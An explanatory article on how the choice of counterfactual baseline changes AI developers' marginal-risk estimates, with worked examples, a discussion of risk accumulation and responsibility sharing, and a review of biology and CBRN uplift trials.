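# Counterfactual baselines chosen by interested parties in AI risk assessments

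## Marginal risk and the baseline it is measured from

A counterfactual baseline is a description of the world without a particular AI model, or without its release, against which an assessor measures how much risk the model adds. AI developers rely on such comparisons when deciding whether to release a model, and they usually choose the baseline themselves. The Chinese company Z.AI faced such a decision with GLM-5.3, a model whose abilities could serve attackers as well as ordinary customers. Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published all the parameters only after finishing its safety evaluations. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for Z.AI, cite this sequence as a practical example of staged release.

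Before publishing a model's parameters, a company has to judge that the model will not add too much risk. How much it adds depends on what it is compared with. Someone planning a cyberattack already has search engines and manuals, and by 2026 also a choice of downloadable models. A strong new model may add a good deal of risk compared with the search engines but almost none compared with the downloadable models.

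Absolute risk is the total risk of a harm when the model is in use, with nothing subtracted. Marginal risk is the part left over once the assessor takes away the risk that would exist anyway. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, a method for comparing an AI system with the process it replaces, write this as a subtraction:

marginal risk = risk in the world with the model − risk in the baseline world

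A positive result means that the model adds risk, and a negative one means that it reduces risk, as could happen if defenders benefited from it more than attackers did. Nobody ever observes both terms, because the world with the model has to be forecast before release, and the baseline world has to be imagined afterward. Chen and colleagues point to the same gap in bail decisions, where a court never learns what a detained defendant would have done if free.

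Uplift is narrower than marginal risk. It is how much better people do at a harmful task, or at a harmless stand-in for it, with a model than without it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review that came out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, notes that studies of marginal risk are often called "uplift studies". The two ideas are easily confused, but estimating risk from uplift also requires estimates of how many people would try, how often they would succeed and how much damage would follow.

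Many large developers explain how they will act on such measurements in a frontier safety framework, a published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from the company's most capable models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. The typical framework names capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards (measures that limit misuse, theft or misbehaviour of a model). In one example from the report, the developer will tighten security and monitor use if a model can meaningfully assist novices in making biological or chemical weapons. The word "meaningfully" implies a comparison, since the help has to exceed what novices could get elsewhere.

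Thresholds of this sort are popular partly because developers can test for them. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) states that a capability threshold is easier to measure than a threshold stated as a level of risk, but tracks the eventual harm less directly.

The comparison matters most for an open-weight model, whose parameters (its "weights") anyone can download, run and modify. Once a company has published the weights, it cannot withdraw a model it has misjudged, as it could if it only sold access over the internet.

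### What a baseline has to specify

"The world without the model" is too vague a baseline for calculating marginal risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) sets out separate scenarios, each with its own actor, target and route of attack, from phishing by low-level criminals to espionage in a state's interest. Its scenario of ransomware against small and medium-sized firms is a good example of how much a usable baseline must specify.

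A baseline has to specify the actor, because a gang that already writes its own malware may gain little from a model that would greatly help a newcomer. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of actor for open-weight models: ordinary users who rely on published methods for bypassing safeguards, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and groups with resources close to a model developer's. They add that these groups supply one another. A professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and repost it, and ordinary users then need no skill to run the result. A baseline that considers only a novice working alone will leave out this help from more capable groups.

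The baseline must also name the task. Ransomware involves finding a way in, moving through the network, encrypting files and extracting payment, and a model may help a great deal with one step and not at all with another. The baseline must also list the tools available to the attacker, including search engines, malware for sale, stolen passwords and other AI models. For AI models, it must state the condition of the safeguards, because a model that refuses to write malware is a different tool from the same model with its refusals trained away. Finally, the baseline needs a date, because both the available tools and the victims' defences change over time. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that an assessor should anticipate how those defences will adapt.

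It is easy to leave out two further items, which are whether a rival is about to release something similar, and with what protections, and the period over which the assessor counts harm. Suppose a company releases a capability three months before a competitor would have. If the competitor's release would have caused the same harm from then on, the company has added three months of risk, though attacks in those months may have effects that last for years. If the company published its model's weights and the competitor would have kept its own private, the added risk doesn't end after three months, because the published copies stay in circulation.

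*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates a baseline, the risk without language models, from the historical frequency of similar events, incident reports and case studies, and then has specialists review each scenario. This suits crimes that people committed before AI existed, but not loss of control, in which humans can no longer direct an AI system. Loss of control can't happen without AI, so the baseline risk is zero and the marginal risk equals the absolute risk.

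### The main kinds of baseline

The simplest baseline is what people could do without AI, using the internet, books and each other. A fixed baseline is similar, but includes the tools available at a named date. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) described Anthropic's framework as using a 2023 baseline to judge a model's risks before safeguards. A rolling baseline includes whatever models and tools are available at the time of the assessment, so it changes whenever someone releases something better.

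Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, draw nearly the same line. Their "pre-AI" baseline has no modern AI systems, or only 2023-level technology, and their "post-AI" baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already out. They found developers inconsistent in specifying which one they meant. (The first label is a little loose, as there were capable chatbots in 2023.)

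Some assessments use human performance as the baseline, comparing the model's score on a task with people's scores. The result depends heavily on which people are chosen, since a model that scores below a senior virologist may score well above a biology student. Human scores also don't measure how much expert help an attacker could get without the model. A model that only equals an expert could add a lot of risk if few experts are willing to help an attacker and copies of the model are easy to get.

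A developer can also compare a new model with one of its own earlier models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) gives the example of a new model that scores consistently lower on biology tests than a model the developer had already judged safe enough to release. Inferring that the new model is also safe enough takes little work and is often sensible, but the inference is only as sound as the earlier judgement. A developer may instead compare its model with a competitor's. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found at least six companies whose frameworks refer to this explicitly or implicitly.

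The last kind of baseline, the expected course of events, is a forecast of what would happen if the developer held back, including rivals' launches, leaks and new defences. It comes closest to the literal meaning of "counterfactual", and the other baselines are in effect simpler substitutes for it, but it is also the hardest to check. A developer could also hold back without shelving the model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues note that an assessor can compare open release with a more restricted one, in which the company keeps the weights and sells access. That comparison was directly relevant to the decision on GLM-5.3, because Z.AI had opened access to the model before it published the weights.

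*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that developers use several of these baselines and have no shared one. Two companies can therefore both report a low marginal risk while measuring different quantities.

### Why compare at all

Other dangerous industries often state absolute limits. In American aviation, according to Ziosi and colleagues, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Aviation regulators can set limits this way because they have data and understand how the machines fail. By contrast, there is no record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to compute a rate. AI developers cannot yet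 follow the aviation regulators, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), because there is little historical data, the failures may be of new kinds, and much depends on how society reacts.

Comparison gets round part of this. In a simple model, the risk of an attack is the number of people who attempt it (N), times the chance that each succeeds (p), times the harm done by a success (S). An assessor may have no idea of N or S and still find, in a trial, that a model doubles p. If the model leaves N and S alone, the ratio of the two risks is then two, whatever their values. The difference is another matter:

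marginal risk = N × S × (p with the model − p in the baseline)

The marginal risk still depends on N and S, which are both unknown. A comparison is therefore most informative when it finds no change in p, because the marginal risk is then zero whatever the values of N and S. If p does change, the developer still has to say how much harm results, which requires at least rough estimates of the absolute quantities it hoped to avoid. A model that tempts more people to try would also change N.

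A second, simpler argument is that information everyone already has should not count against a new model. A chatbot that repeats a page from a public textbook gives nobody a new ability, and an assessment that counted every crime the textbook could assist as a risk of the chatbot would have to treat encyclopedias as dangerous too. Tse and colleagues accept this argument for open-weight releases. They regard a model's added risk as minimal where it only replicates abilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. They also say that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with such alternatives.

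Marginal risk has a precedent outside AI in GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"), a principle in European transport regulation under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This presupposes that the existing state is tolerable. Chen and colleagues observe that organisations often accept an incumbent system because it has not yet failed badly, without anyone having measured its risks. Calculating only the difference in risk between the new system and the incumbent does not fix this problem.

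The forum post *marginal risk is bs* rejects the whole approach as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. It gives the example of a laboratory whose poor security carries a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. That 1% would be no smaller if other laboratories were careless too. The objection is a good one against baselines that include other people's negligence, but it is much weaker against a baseline of textbooks and search engines, which AI developers did not create and could not remove by holding back. Much of the argument over marginal risk depends on which kind of baseline a company uses.

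Experts favour the idea with reservations. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* found a "high-level consensus" that assessors should judge the risks of greater openness by marginal risk. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues are more guarded. They present marginal risk as one approach to open-weight models, call the estimates complex and dependent on context, and warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases.

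### Who chooses the baseline

In practice the developer chooses the baseline, mostly because it alone has full access to the model, the internal test results and the details of the safeguards before release, and because it sets the launch date that the assessment has to meet. Bengio and colleagues report that there is no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases the model.

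The developer is also an interested party, meaning someone who gains or loses from the assessment's result. Safeguards take money and time, and Williams and colleagues suggest that companies may fear losing ground to rivals that skip them. They also note that a reputation for caution can attract customers and staff, which gives companies a reason to adopt safeguards.

| Baseline | What the developer gains | What the developer gives up |
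|---|---|---|
| No AI | A stable comparison that rivals cannot shift, and credit for caution | The added risk usually looks largest, so safeguards fall due soonest |
| Fixed date | The same stability, with no need to test rivals' current models | Its obligations stay put while less careful rivals move ahead |
| Human performance | Room to pick experts, whom the model may not match | A novice comparison can make the model look dangerous |
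| Its own previous model | Results already in hand, and often a small step to explain | A large jump in ability shows at once |
| A competitor's model | Cheaper safeguards where the competitor's are weak | It needs facts about the other model that it may not have |
| Expected course of events | A forecast that outsiders can hardly refute | Sceptics have little reason to accept it |

Other parties also have an interest in which baseline is chosen. A company that sells only closed models benefits if the comparison makes open-weight release look reckless, and a government may want a national champion cleared quickly. Some of the literature on baselines also comes from interested parties. For example, the warning that a fixed baseline could handicap a careful developer may be right, but it appears in a report from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers.

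Having an interest in the result is not evidence of bad faith. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards while still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them, as Williams and colleagues recount. A company seeking the least demanding reading of its own rules would have waited for proof. Developers can also choose a convenient baseline without intending to mislead. A team with three weeks until launch will tend to compare the new model with the last one it tested, because it already has those results.

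## How the baseline changes the result

The choice of baseline can decide whether a model counts as dangerous, even when everyone agrees about what the model can do. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a novice attempting some harmful task succeeds 2% of the time with no AI, 3% with the best models of 2023, 9% with the best model that anyone can download free today, and 10% with a new model that a company wants to release.

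| Baseline | Success rate in the baseline | Added by the new model | Ratio | Does the new model double the chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | 8 percentage points | 5 | Yes |
| Best models of 2023 | 3% | 7 percentage points | 3.3 | Yes |
| Best free model today | 9% | 1 percentage point | 1.1 | No |

In every 1,000 attempts, novices with the new model succeed 100 times. That is 80 more successes than with no AI, but only 10 more than with today's free model. If the company has promised stronger safeguards for any model that doubles a novice's chance of success, the new model meets that threshold if the baseline is no AI or the world of 2023, but not if it is today's free model. The company could then avoid the safeguards by choosing that free model as the baseline, without disputing any of the measurements.

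The result also depends on whether the company states its rule as a ratio or as a difference. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give an example of a limit in percentage points: the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of points. A ratio behaves differently when the baseline is very low or very high. A model that raises the chance of a rare disaster from 0.01% to 0.05% has multiplied it by five while adding only 0.04 points. Once the baseline has passed 50%, no model can double it, so a company with a doubling rule and a rolling baseline would never again have to apply the stronger safeguards. A limit in points avoids both problems, but someone still has to choose the baseline.

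All the figures in the table are correct. If a government wants to know how much more dangerous novices have become since they got access to AI, the answer is eight points. If the company wants to know what this particular release would change, given that the free model is already out, the answer is roughly one point. Readers are misled when a company reports one point and they take it to mean that AI has made little difference to the danger.

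### What a trial can detect

The example gives the success rates, but a real assessor has to estimate them, often by running a trial in which some participants use the new model and a comparison group works without it. The baseline determines what the comparison group may use, which greatly affects how many people the trial needs.

Researchers usually call a difference "significant" if a gap at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time when there was no real difference. They also usually aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a significant result if the difference is real and as large as they expect. With those two conventions, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

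n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the two groups. Detecting 2% against 10% takes roughly 135 people per group. Detecting 9% against 10% takes about 13,500, a hundred times as many. Most of the increase comes from the square in the formula: a gap one-eighth the size needs 64 times the people. The rest arises because results vary more from group to group at a success rate of 9% than at 2%.

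Nobody will recruit 27,000 novices for a trial like this. Suppose the company recruits 135 per group and gives the comparison group today's free model. On average, about 12 people in the comparison group will succeed, against 13 or 14 in the group with the new model. The chance of a significant result is about 6%, barely above the 5% chance if the two models were identical. The company will almost certainly be able to report, truthfully, that it found no significant uplift.

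But failing to detect a difference doesn't show that there is none. If 12 people succeed in one group and 14 in the other, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about −5.6 to +8.5 points. The trial is too small to tell whether the new model is slightly less useful to attackers than the free one or adds 8 points, as much as the whole gap between no AI and the new model in the example.

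An assessor who wants to show that an increase is small has to decide beforehand what increase would be tolerable, and then run a trial large enough to rule out anything bigger. If the new model were really no better than the free one, with both at 9%, ruling out an increase of two points would take about 3,200 people per group. That is still a lot of people, but a finding of "less than two points" would be informative.

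So a strong baseline helps the developer by making the expected effect both smaller and harder to detect. With a weak baseline, such as no AI, the company could easily detect the 8-point gain, but novices could already get 7 of those points from a free download, so attributing all 8 to the new model would exaggerate the effect of its release.

### Attackers who would not have used the existing model

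The figure of one point depends on an assumption that is easy to miss, namely that every attacker would otherwise have used the best free model. Some might not know about it, or might not manage to run it. Let s be the share of attackers who would have used the free model, and suppose that the rest would have used no AI. If all of them take up the new model once it is out, then in percentage points

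marginal risk = 10 − [9s + 2(1 − s)] = 8 − 7s

The marginal risk is one point if everyone would have used the free model (s = 1) and eight points if nobody would have (s = 0). At s = 0.5 it is 4.5 points, more than four times what the company would report by assuming that everyone switches.

The doubling rule also depends on s. The success rate in this mixed baseline is 2 + 7s, so the new model doubles it whenever s is no more than three-sevenths, or about 43%. A company must therefore adopt the stronger safeguards if it puts the share at 40%, but not if it puts it at 50%. Probably no one has good enough data on would-be attackers to tell 40% from 50%, so the company would be relying on a guess about their habits, however carefully it had tested the models.

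The formula is also a weighted average of the gains to two groups of attackers. Those who would have used the free model gain one point from the new one, and those who would have used nothing gain eight. This assumes that every attacker adopts the new model. If half of the attackers would have used the free model, and only half of the others adopt the new one, the marginal risk falls from 4.5 points to 2.5. A popular chatbot from a famous company might therefore add more risk than an obscure model of equal ability, because it reaches people who would never have looked for downloadable weights. An assessor who only checks that an equally capable model exists will miss this difference.

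### Small steps that add up

Now suppose novices' chance of success rose from 2% to 10% over eight releases, each adding one percentage point. With a rolling baseline, each developer correctly reports an added risk of one point. The first release multiplies the chance of success by 1.5, and this factor shrinks with each release, falling to 1.1 for the last. Because no model doubles the chance, no company has to adopt the stronger safeguards, even though the chance has risen fivefold. With a no-AI baseline, the second release would have triggered the safeguards by raising the chance to 4%, double the original 2%.

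A trial with 135 people per group would probably fail to detect any of these steps. Even the first, from 2% to 3%, would need about 3,800 per group. But a trial with 135 per group that compared the last model with no AI would probably detect the total increase.

This can happen even when each step is large. If each release multiplied the chance of success by 1.9, just under the doubling rule, six releases would take it from 2% to 94%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this kind of exponential growth where developers use existing models as the baseline, and calls it a "slippery slope" for a developer to justify each open-weight release by comparison with its last one. It also acknowledges that comparing a new model with other available models, as well as with the Web, could be valuable when assessing a particular release. Such a comparison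 informs one decision, but using it as a standing rule puts no limit on the total increase in risk.

This worry is widespread, and developers share it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the problem "risk creep" in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. Ziosi and colleagues compare it to slowly boiling a frog, and add that competitive benchmarking against peers' models may foster a false sense of safety. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) says that assessors who measure each model against earlier AI may come to regard growing potential for harm as acceptable progress.

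In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen argue that if developers moved toward post-AI baselines, each new model could appear to add an acceptable amount of risk while the combined risk became unacceptable. They recommend that developers say which kind of baseline they are using, disclose more about what affects risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it is unacceptably high.

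Stating which baseline is in use would take a developer almost no effort, and it would clear up the confusion in the worked example, since "one point more than the best free model" is much harder to misread than "one point". But disclosure wouldn't stop the risk from accumulating, and eight increases of one point each would still bring the total to 10% even if developers disclosed every baseline. Preparing to reduce the aggregate risk is a more direct remedy but much harder to carry out, because no single developer controls the aggregate. Someone would have to track the total, decide what level is too high and have the power to act on it.

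A fixed baseline would expose the accumulation, but it has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum argues that developers may be unable to sustain one without industry-wide or international standards, and that threats change over time, partly for reasons unrelated to AI. In the worked example, if every attacker already uses the free model, a company that holds back its own model prevents only one point of risk, however bad the comparison with 2023 looks. The 2023 figure may also be out of date if defences have improved since then. These are good reasons not to base a release decision on a fixed baseline alone, but weaker reasons for leaving it out of the report, since a developer can publish comparisons with both baselines.

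Developers also control how much they change between releases. In the forum post that likened AI companies to a laboratory with careless security, machine-learning researcher David Scott Krueger points out that a company can shrink the marginal risk of every release by releasing more often, without slowing down. A cap on how fast risk may rise could address this if there were only one developer, though Krueger says he has not seen anyone propose one. With ten developers each adding 1% a month, total risk would still rise by 10% a month.

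### Two developers pointing at each other

Two developers releasing models at the same time can produce a result similar to accumulation over a series of releases. Suppose that companies A and B each have a model that would raise novices' success rate from 2% to 10%, and that the rate would still be 10% with both models available because an attacker needs only one. Company A expects B to release its model and concludes that releasing its own would add no risk. B reasons the same way about A. Each calculates a marginal risk of zero and releases its model, and together they raise the success rate by 8 percentage points.

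Each company has correctly calculated what its own model adds if the other company releases. But each treats the other's release as a fact when it is still a decision, and one that may depend on what the first company does. Koessler and colleagues also raise the concern that developers might all behave recklessly because each expects its rivals to.

The zeros also depend on the kind of harm, because they are correct only if a second dangerous model gives attackers nothing that the first did not. Williams and colleagues point out that loss of control is unlikely to work this way. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second such model could double the chance, because either might escape. The second company can't excuse that added 1% by pointing to its rival, even when risk is counted in the way most favorable to it.

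Where the harm does overlap, the standard way to divide it is a method the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the gains of cooperation. Each participant's share is the average of what it adds on arrival, taken over every order in which the participants could have arrived. If A releases first, A adds 8 points and B adds nothing, and if B releases first, the reverse is true. Each company's share is therefore 4 points.

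Shapley shares always sum to the total, whereas the companies' own figures sum to zero even though the true total is 8. The method also works in the reverse case, where neither model is dangerous alone but attackers gain 8 points by combining them. Each company could then say that its model adds 8 points when the other is already available, for a sum of 16, but the Shapley shares are again 4 and 4.

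These shares assign responsibility but don't predict what a decision will change. If B has already published its weights, A prevents nothing by holding back, whatever A's share is. The shares also shrink as more companies join. With four interchangeable models, each company's share would be 2 points, so all four could stay under a limit of 3 points per company while the total remained at 8. A regulator who used Shapley shares would therefore also need a limit on the total.

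Courts have faced a similar problem with asbestos. English law normally applies a "but-for" test, under which the claimant must show that the damage would not have happened without the defendant's wrongful conduct. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway because of the other four. If a court applied the test strictly, all five owners would escape liability, but Williams and colleagues note that some courts would hold them all liable.

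The UK Supreme Court case *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011) comes even closer to the arithmetic of the worked example. Enid Costello had died of mesothelioma after her employer, Greif, exposed her to asbestos. Everyone breathes in a little asbestos from the general environment, and Greif had added only 18% to that background exposure. The company argued that it should be liable only if it had more than doubled the exposure, in effect using the already polluted environment as the baseline. The court rejected the argument and held Greif liable. Under the special rule for mesothelioma, anyone who wrongfully exposes a victim to enough asbestos to materially increase the risk of the disease can have to pay for all the damage.

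The analogy has limits. Judges created the special rule because medical science could not establish which exposure had caused the disease, so victims could never have passed the ordinary test. Those cases lacked evidence, whereas in the five mines everyone knows there was more than enough asbestos to cause the illness. The rule also applies only to defendants who have already breached a duty, and whether a developer breaches one by releasing a model is a separate question. For illnesses that get worse with each exposure, such as asbestosis, English courts have sometimes made each defendant pay only for its own share, which is closer in spirit to Shapley's method. Still, the asbestos cases are a useful precedent against the idea that a small addition to a bad background is automatically excusable.

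### The argument over reasoning at the margin

Krueger rejects marginal risk altogether, but his laboratory comparison only partly supports his position. Williams and colleagues note that people in biosecurity research sometimes reason at the margin, because the risk from one more laboratory may seem fairly low if several already work with a virus. But those laboratories, unlike AI developers, operate under strict regulatory oversight.

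Krueger's more practical argument is based on the number of frontier developers, which he puts at between three and ten. A single developer's marginal risk should then naively be a third to a tenth of the total. If the total is an unacceptable chance of human extinction, he argues, that fraction of it is unlikely to be acceptable either.

One commenter replied with a counterexample. Suppose there are three developers, each with an 80% chance of building a superintelligence capable of killing everyone, and whichever builds one first has only a 10% chance of having made it safe enough. The chance of catastrophe is then 89.28%. With two developers it would be 86.4%, so the third adds only 2.88 points, far less than a third of the total. A single developer would already bring a 72% chance of catastrophe, so most of the danger comes from having any developers at all.

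Krueger accepted the correction. He noted that the naive estimate works better when the risks are small. If three developers each carry an independent 1% risk, the total is about 2.97%, and the third developer adds 0.98 percentage points, almost exactly a third of the total. He also acknowledged that the developers' risks are correlated because they use similar technology, which tends to reduce what each one adds.

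The counterexample is good, but it reduces the third developer's responsibility less than it seems to. The three developers are identical, so the Shapley method gives each a third of the 89.28 points, or nearly 30. The commenter is right about what would change if one developer dropped out while the other two carried on, but Krueger's naive fraction is still a reasonable measure of each developer's share of responsibility. The commenter also conceded that a marginal calculation ignores the possibility of coordination and the greater chance that someone will defect when more parties are involved.

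On coordination, Krueger suggests that if a single project really carried so high a risk of extinction, its own developer would probably not want to start it. The situation would then resemble a stag hunt, in which everyone does best by cooperating but will cooperate only if they trust the others to. It would be less like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, a developer's choice depends on what it expects its rivals to do. A baseline that assumes the rivals will go ahead therefore excludes the best outcome from the calculation.

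Another commenter objected that nobody makes the argument Krueger was attacking. People work at AI companies, the commenter said, because they think their involvement improves the odds of a good future, not because they think their marginal risk is low. Krueger replied that he was criticising the acceptance of marginal risk as an official concept, whatever individuals' motives. That seems a fair answer, since several companies have written the concept into their safety frameworks. The commenter's defence also relies on a counterfactual baseline. Saying that a company improves the odds means comparing the actual world with one in which the company stayed out, and the people making that comparison usually work at the company.

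## Comparison groups in uplift trials and capability tests

The worked example used invented success rates. Researchers estimate real ones by running uplift trials, in which the baseline is whatever the comparison group may use. This represents the world without the model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt harmless tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Everyone had the internet, and 77 people could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Four of those 77 people (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%).

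### How design choices move the result

The choice of participants affects measured uplift, which tends to be small both for experts, who may succeed without help, and for complete beginners, who may fail even with it. Hong and colleagues accepted people with up to two weeks of hands-on experience, and half of the participants were studying a biological science. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) set a minimum as well as a maximum level of training. Participants in its biology group needed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a degree in the field. Selecting people near the level where help matters most should raise the measured uplift.

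A trial can miss uplift if its tasks leave out steps where AI might help, or make that help unnecessary. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so their trial could not detect any help that AI gives with either. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of computer-based biology problems, and those with AI did better on seven. For the eighth, the researchers gave every participant the published paper containing the central method. The group without AI averaged 0.58 out of 1, and the group with AI averaged 0.53. The researchers also left out part of the instructions by mistake, so these scores are rough. They suspect that the models had less to contribute because participants could read the method in the paper instead of searching for it.

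Participants in the laboratory trial could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but they could not post questions or send email. A real novice could ask a stranger online, and a chatbot partly substitutes for that stranger, so the ban probably increased the measured uplift. Hong and colleagues also strengthened the AI group by using models without safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) and letting people switch freely among three companies' products. A trial of one model with its safeguards on would probably find less uplift.

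Extra time helps whichever group is still making progress. Hong and colleagues scheduled 39 four-hour sessions, enough for someone without AI to watch many videos and make several failed attempts. The group with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. A trial that records only who has finished by the deadline will miss a lead like that unless the deadline falls while the AI group is still ahead.

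Training people to use AI should increase the uplift. Everyone in the laboratory trial took a four-hour course beforehand, yet 40% of the group with AI never uploaded an image to a model. Zhang and colleagues found that the models alone often outscored the novices using them, so those novices were evidently not getting the full benefit. A determined attacker could spend months learning to use the models more effectively.

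Most of the people who did written tasks for Zhang and colleagues earned an hourly wage with no reward for correct answers. The researchers reasoned that this left little incentive to cheat, but it also left little incentive to persist. Persisting is harder without AI, so flat pay probably hurts the comparison group's performance more than the AI group's.

Whether a trial finds an effect can depend on how it is scored. AI made no detectable difference to completion of the core tasks in the laboratory. But when Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, the group with AI was ahead at 21 of them. They also pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A company could truthfully report any of these findings, so it matters that the researchers registered completion as their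 main outcome before they started. One of the trial's funders was the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. The Forum was consulted on the design but had no authority over it.

A strong comparison group can make a decision threshold impossible to reach if the threshold is a multiple of that group's score. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The comparison group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The forum post *claude 4 you safety and alignment* points out that if such a trial is judged by whether uplift reaches a factor of five, a comparison score of 25% would require the other group to score an impossible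 125%. A reply quoted in the post conceded that the metric is "a bit weird in the way it caps out" and pointed to other measures.

No model could have met such a rule, just as no model can double a baseline above 50%. If the comparison group had scored 10%, the model's users would have needed to score only 50%. The rule did not determine the outcome in this case. According to Zhang and colleagues, notable uplift in the trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards.

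### Results of the main trials

Early studies were small and involved no laboratory work. According to Gupta and colleagues, the research organisation RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. It found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64). With 15 teams, the study could have detected only a very large effect, and the models dated from the summer of 2023. Hong and colleagues class this work and OpenAI's study of the same period as tests of planning and finding information. Trials remained rare afterwards. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison of seven developers lists only one human uplift trial, Anthropic's.

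Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked for Amazon, ran a much larger trial of an unreleased model. Their 527 participants drafted plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group had only a search engine, another had the model from the start, and a third used the search engine on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model. Only the radiological plans met the criteria for material uplift. The team added safeguards before wider release, retested the model and reported that it no longer exceeded the thresholds.

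Nobody in this trial spent a second day revising with only the search engine. People often improve a plan when they come back to it, so some of the revision gains attributed to the model may have come from the extra day. But the decision rule makes uplift harder to find, because it requires significant gains both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. For example, revised chemical plans improved in their operational parts but did not meet the rule.

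Anthropic has continued to run trials, and its 2026 system card (the report a developer publishes about a model's testing) for Claude Mythos Preview includes one on virology protocols and another on a catastrophic biological scenario. According to *RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of the card, average scores in the virology trial ranged from 0.27 for the comparison group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview in an agentic set-up. A fivefold rule would have been impossible to meet here too.

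| Trial | Participants | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's early study | 15 teams | Internet only | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Groups of 8–10 | Basic internet resources | Notable uplift over a comparison score of 25% |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Internet with AI blocked | 6.6% completed the core tasks without AI, 5.2% with it |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Internet with AI forbidden | Accuracy about 5% without AI, over 17% with it |
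| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | Search engine | Material uplift for one of four weapon types |

### Why the two 2026 biology studies disagree

The laboratory trial found no significant uplift in its main outcome, but the computer-based study found a large uplift. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. That figure appears to be an odds ratio, because accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is still a large gain but closer to three and a half times.

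Most of the disagreement probably comes from the kind of work involved. Someone answering a multiple-choice question can pass on the model's answer, but someone in a laboratory still has to do the physical work, such as keeping cells alive. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a technique by watching it than by reading about it. Because the comparison group also had YouTube, there was less for AI to add.

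The models also made more mistakes on some laboratory tasks than on others. They could give usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, a task that 69% of the group with AI succeeded at, compared with 55% of the group without it. They often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Participants with AI requested their materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones.

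The laboratory result is also much less certain than it looks. Hong and colleagues had assumed that about 19% of the comparison group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI having more than doubled the rate.

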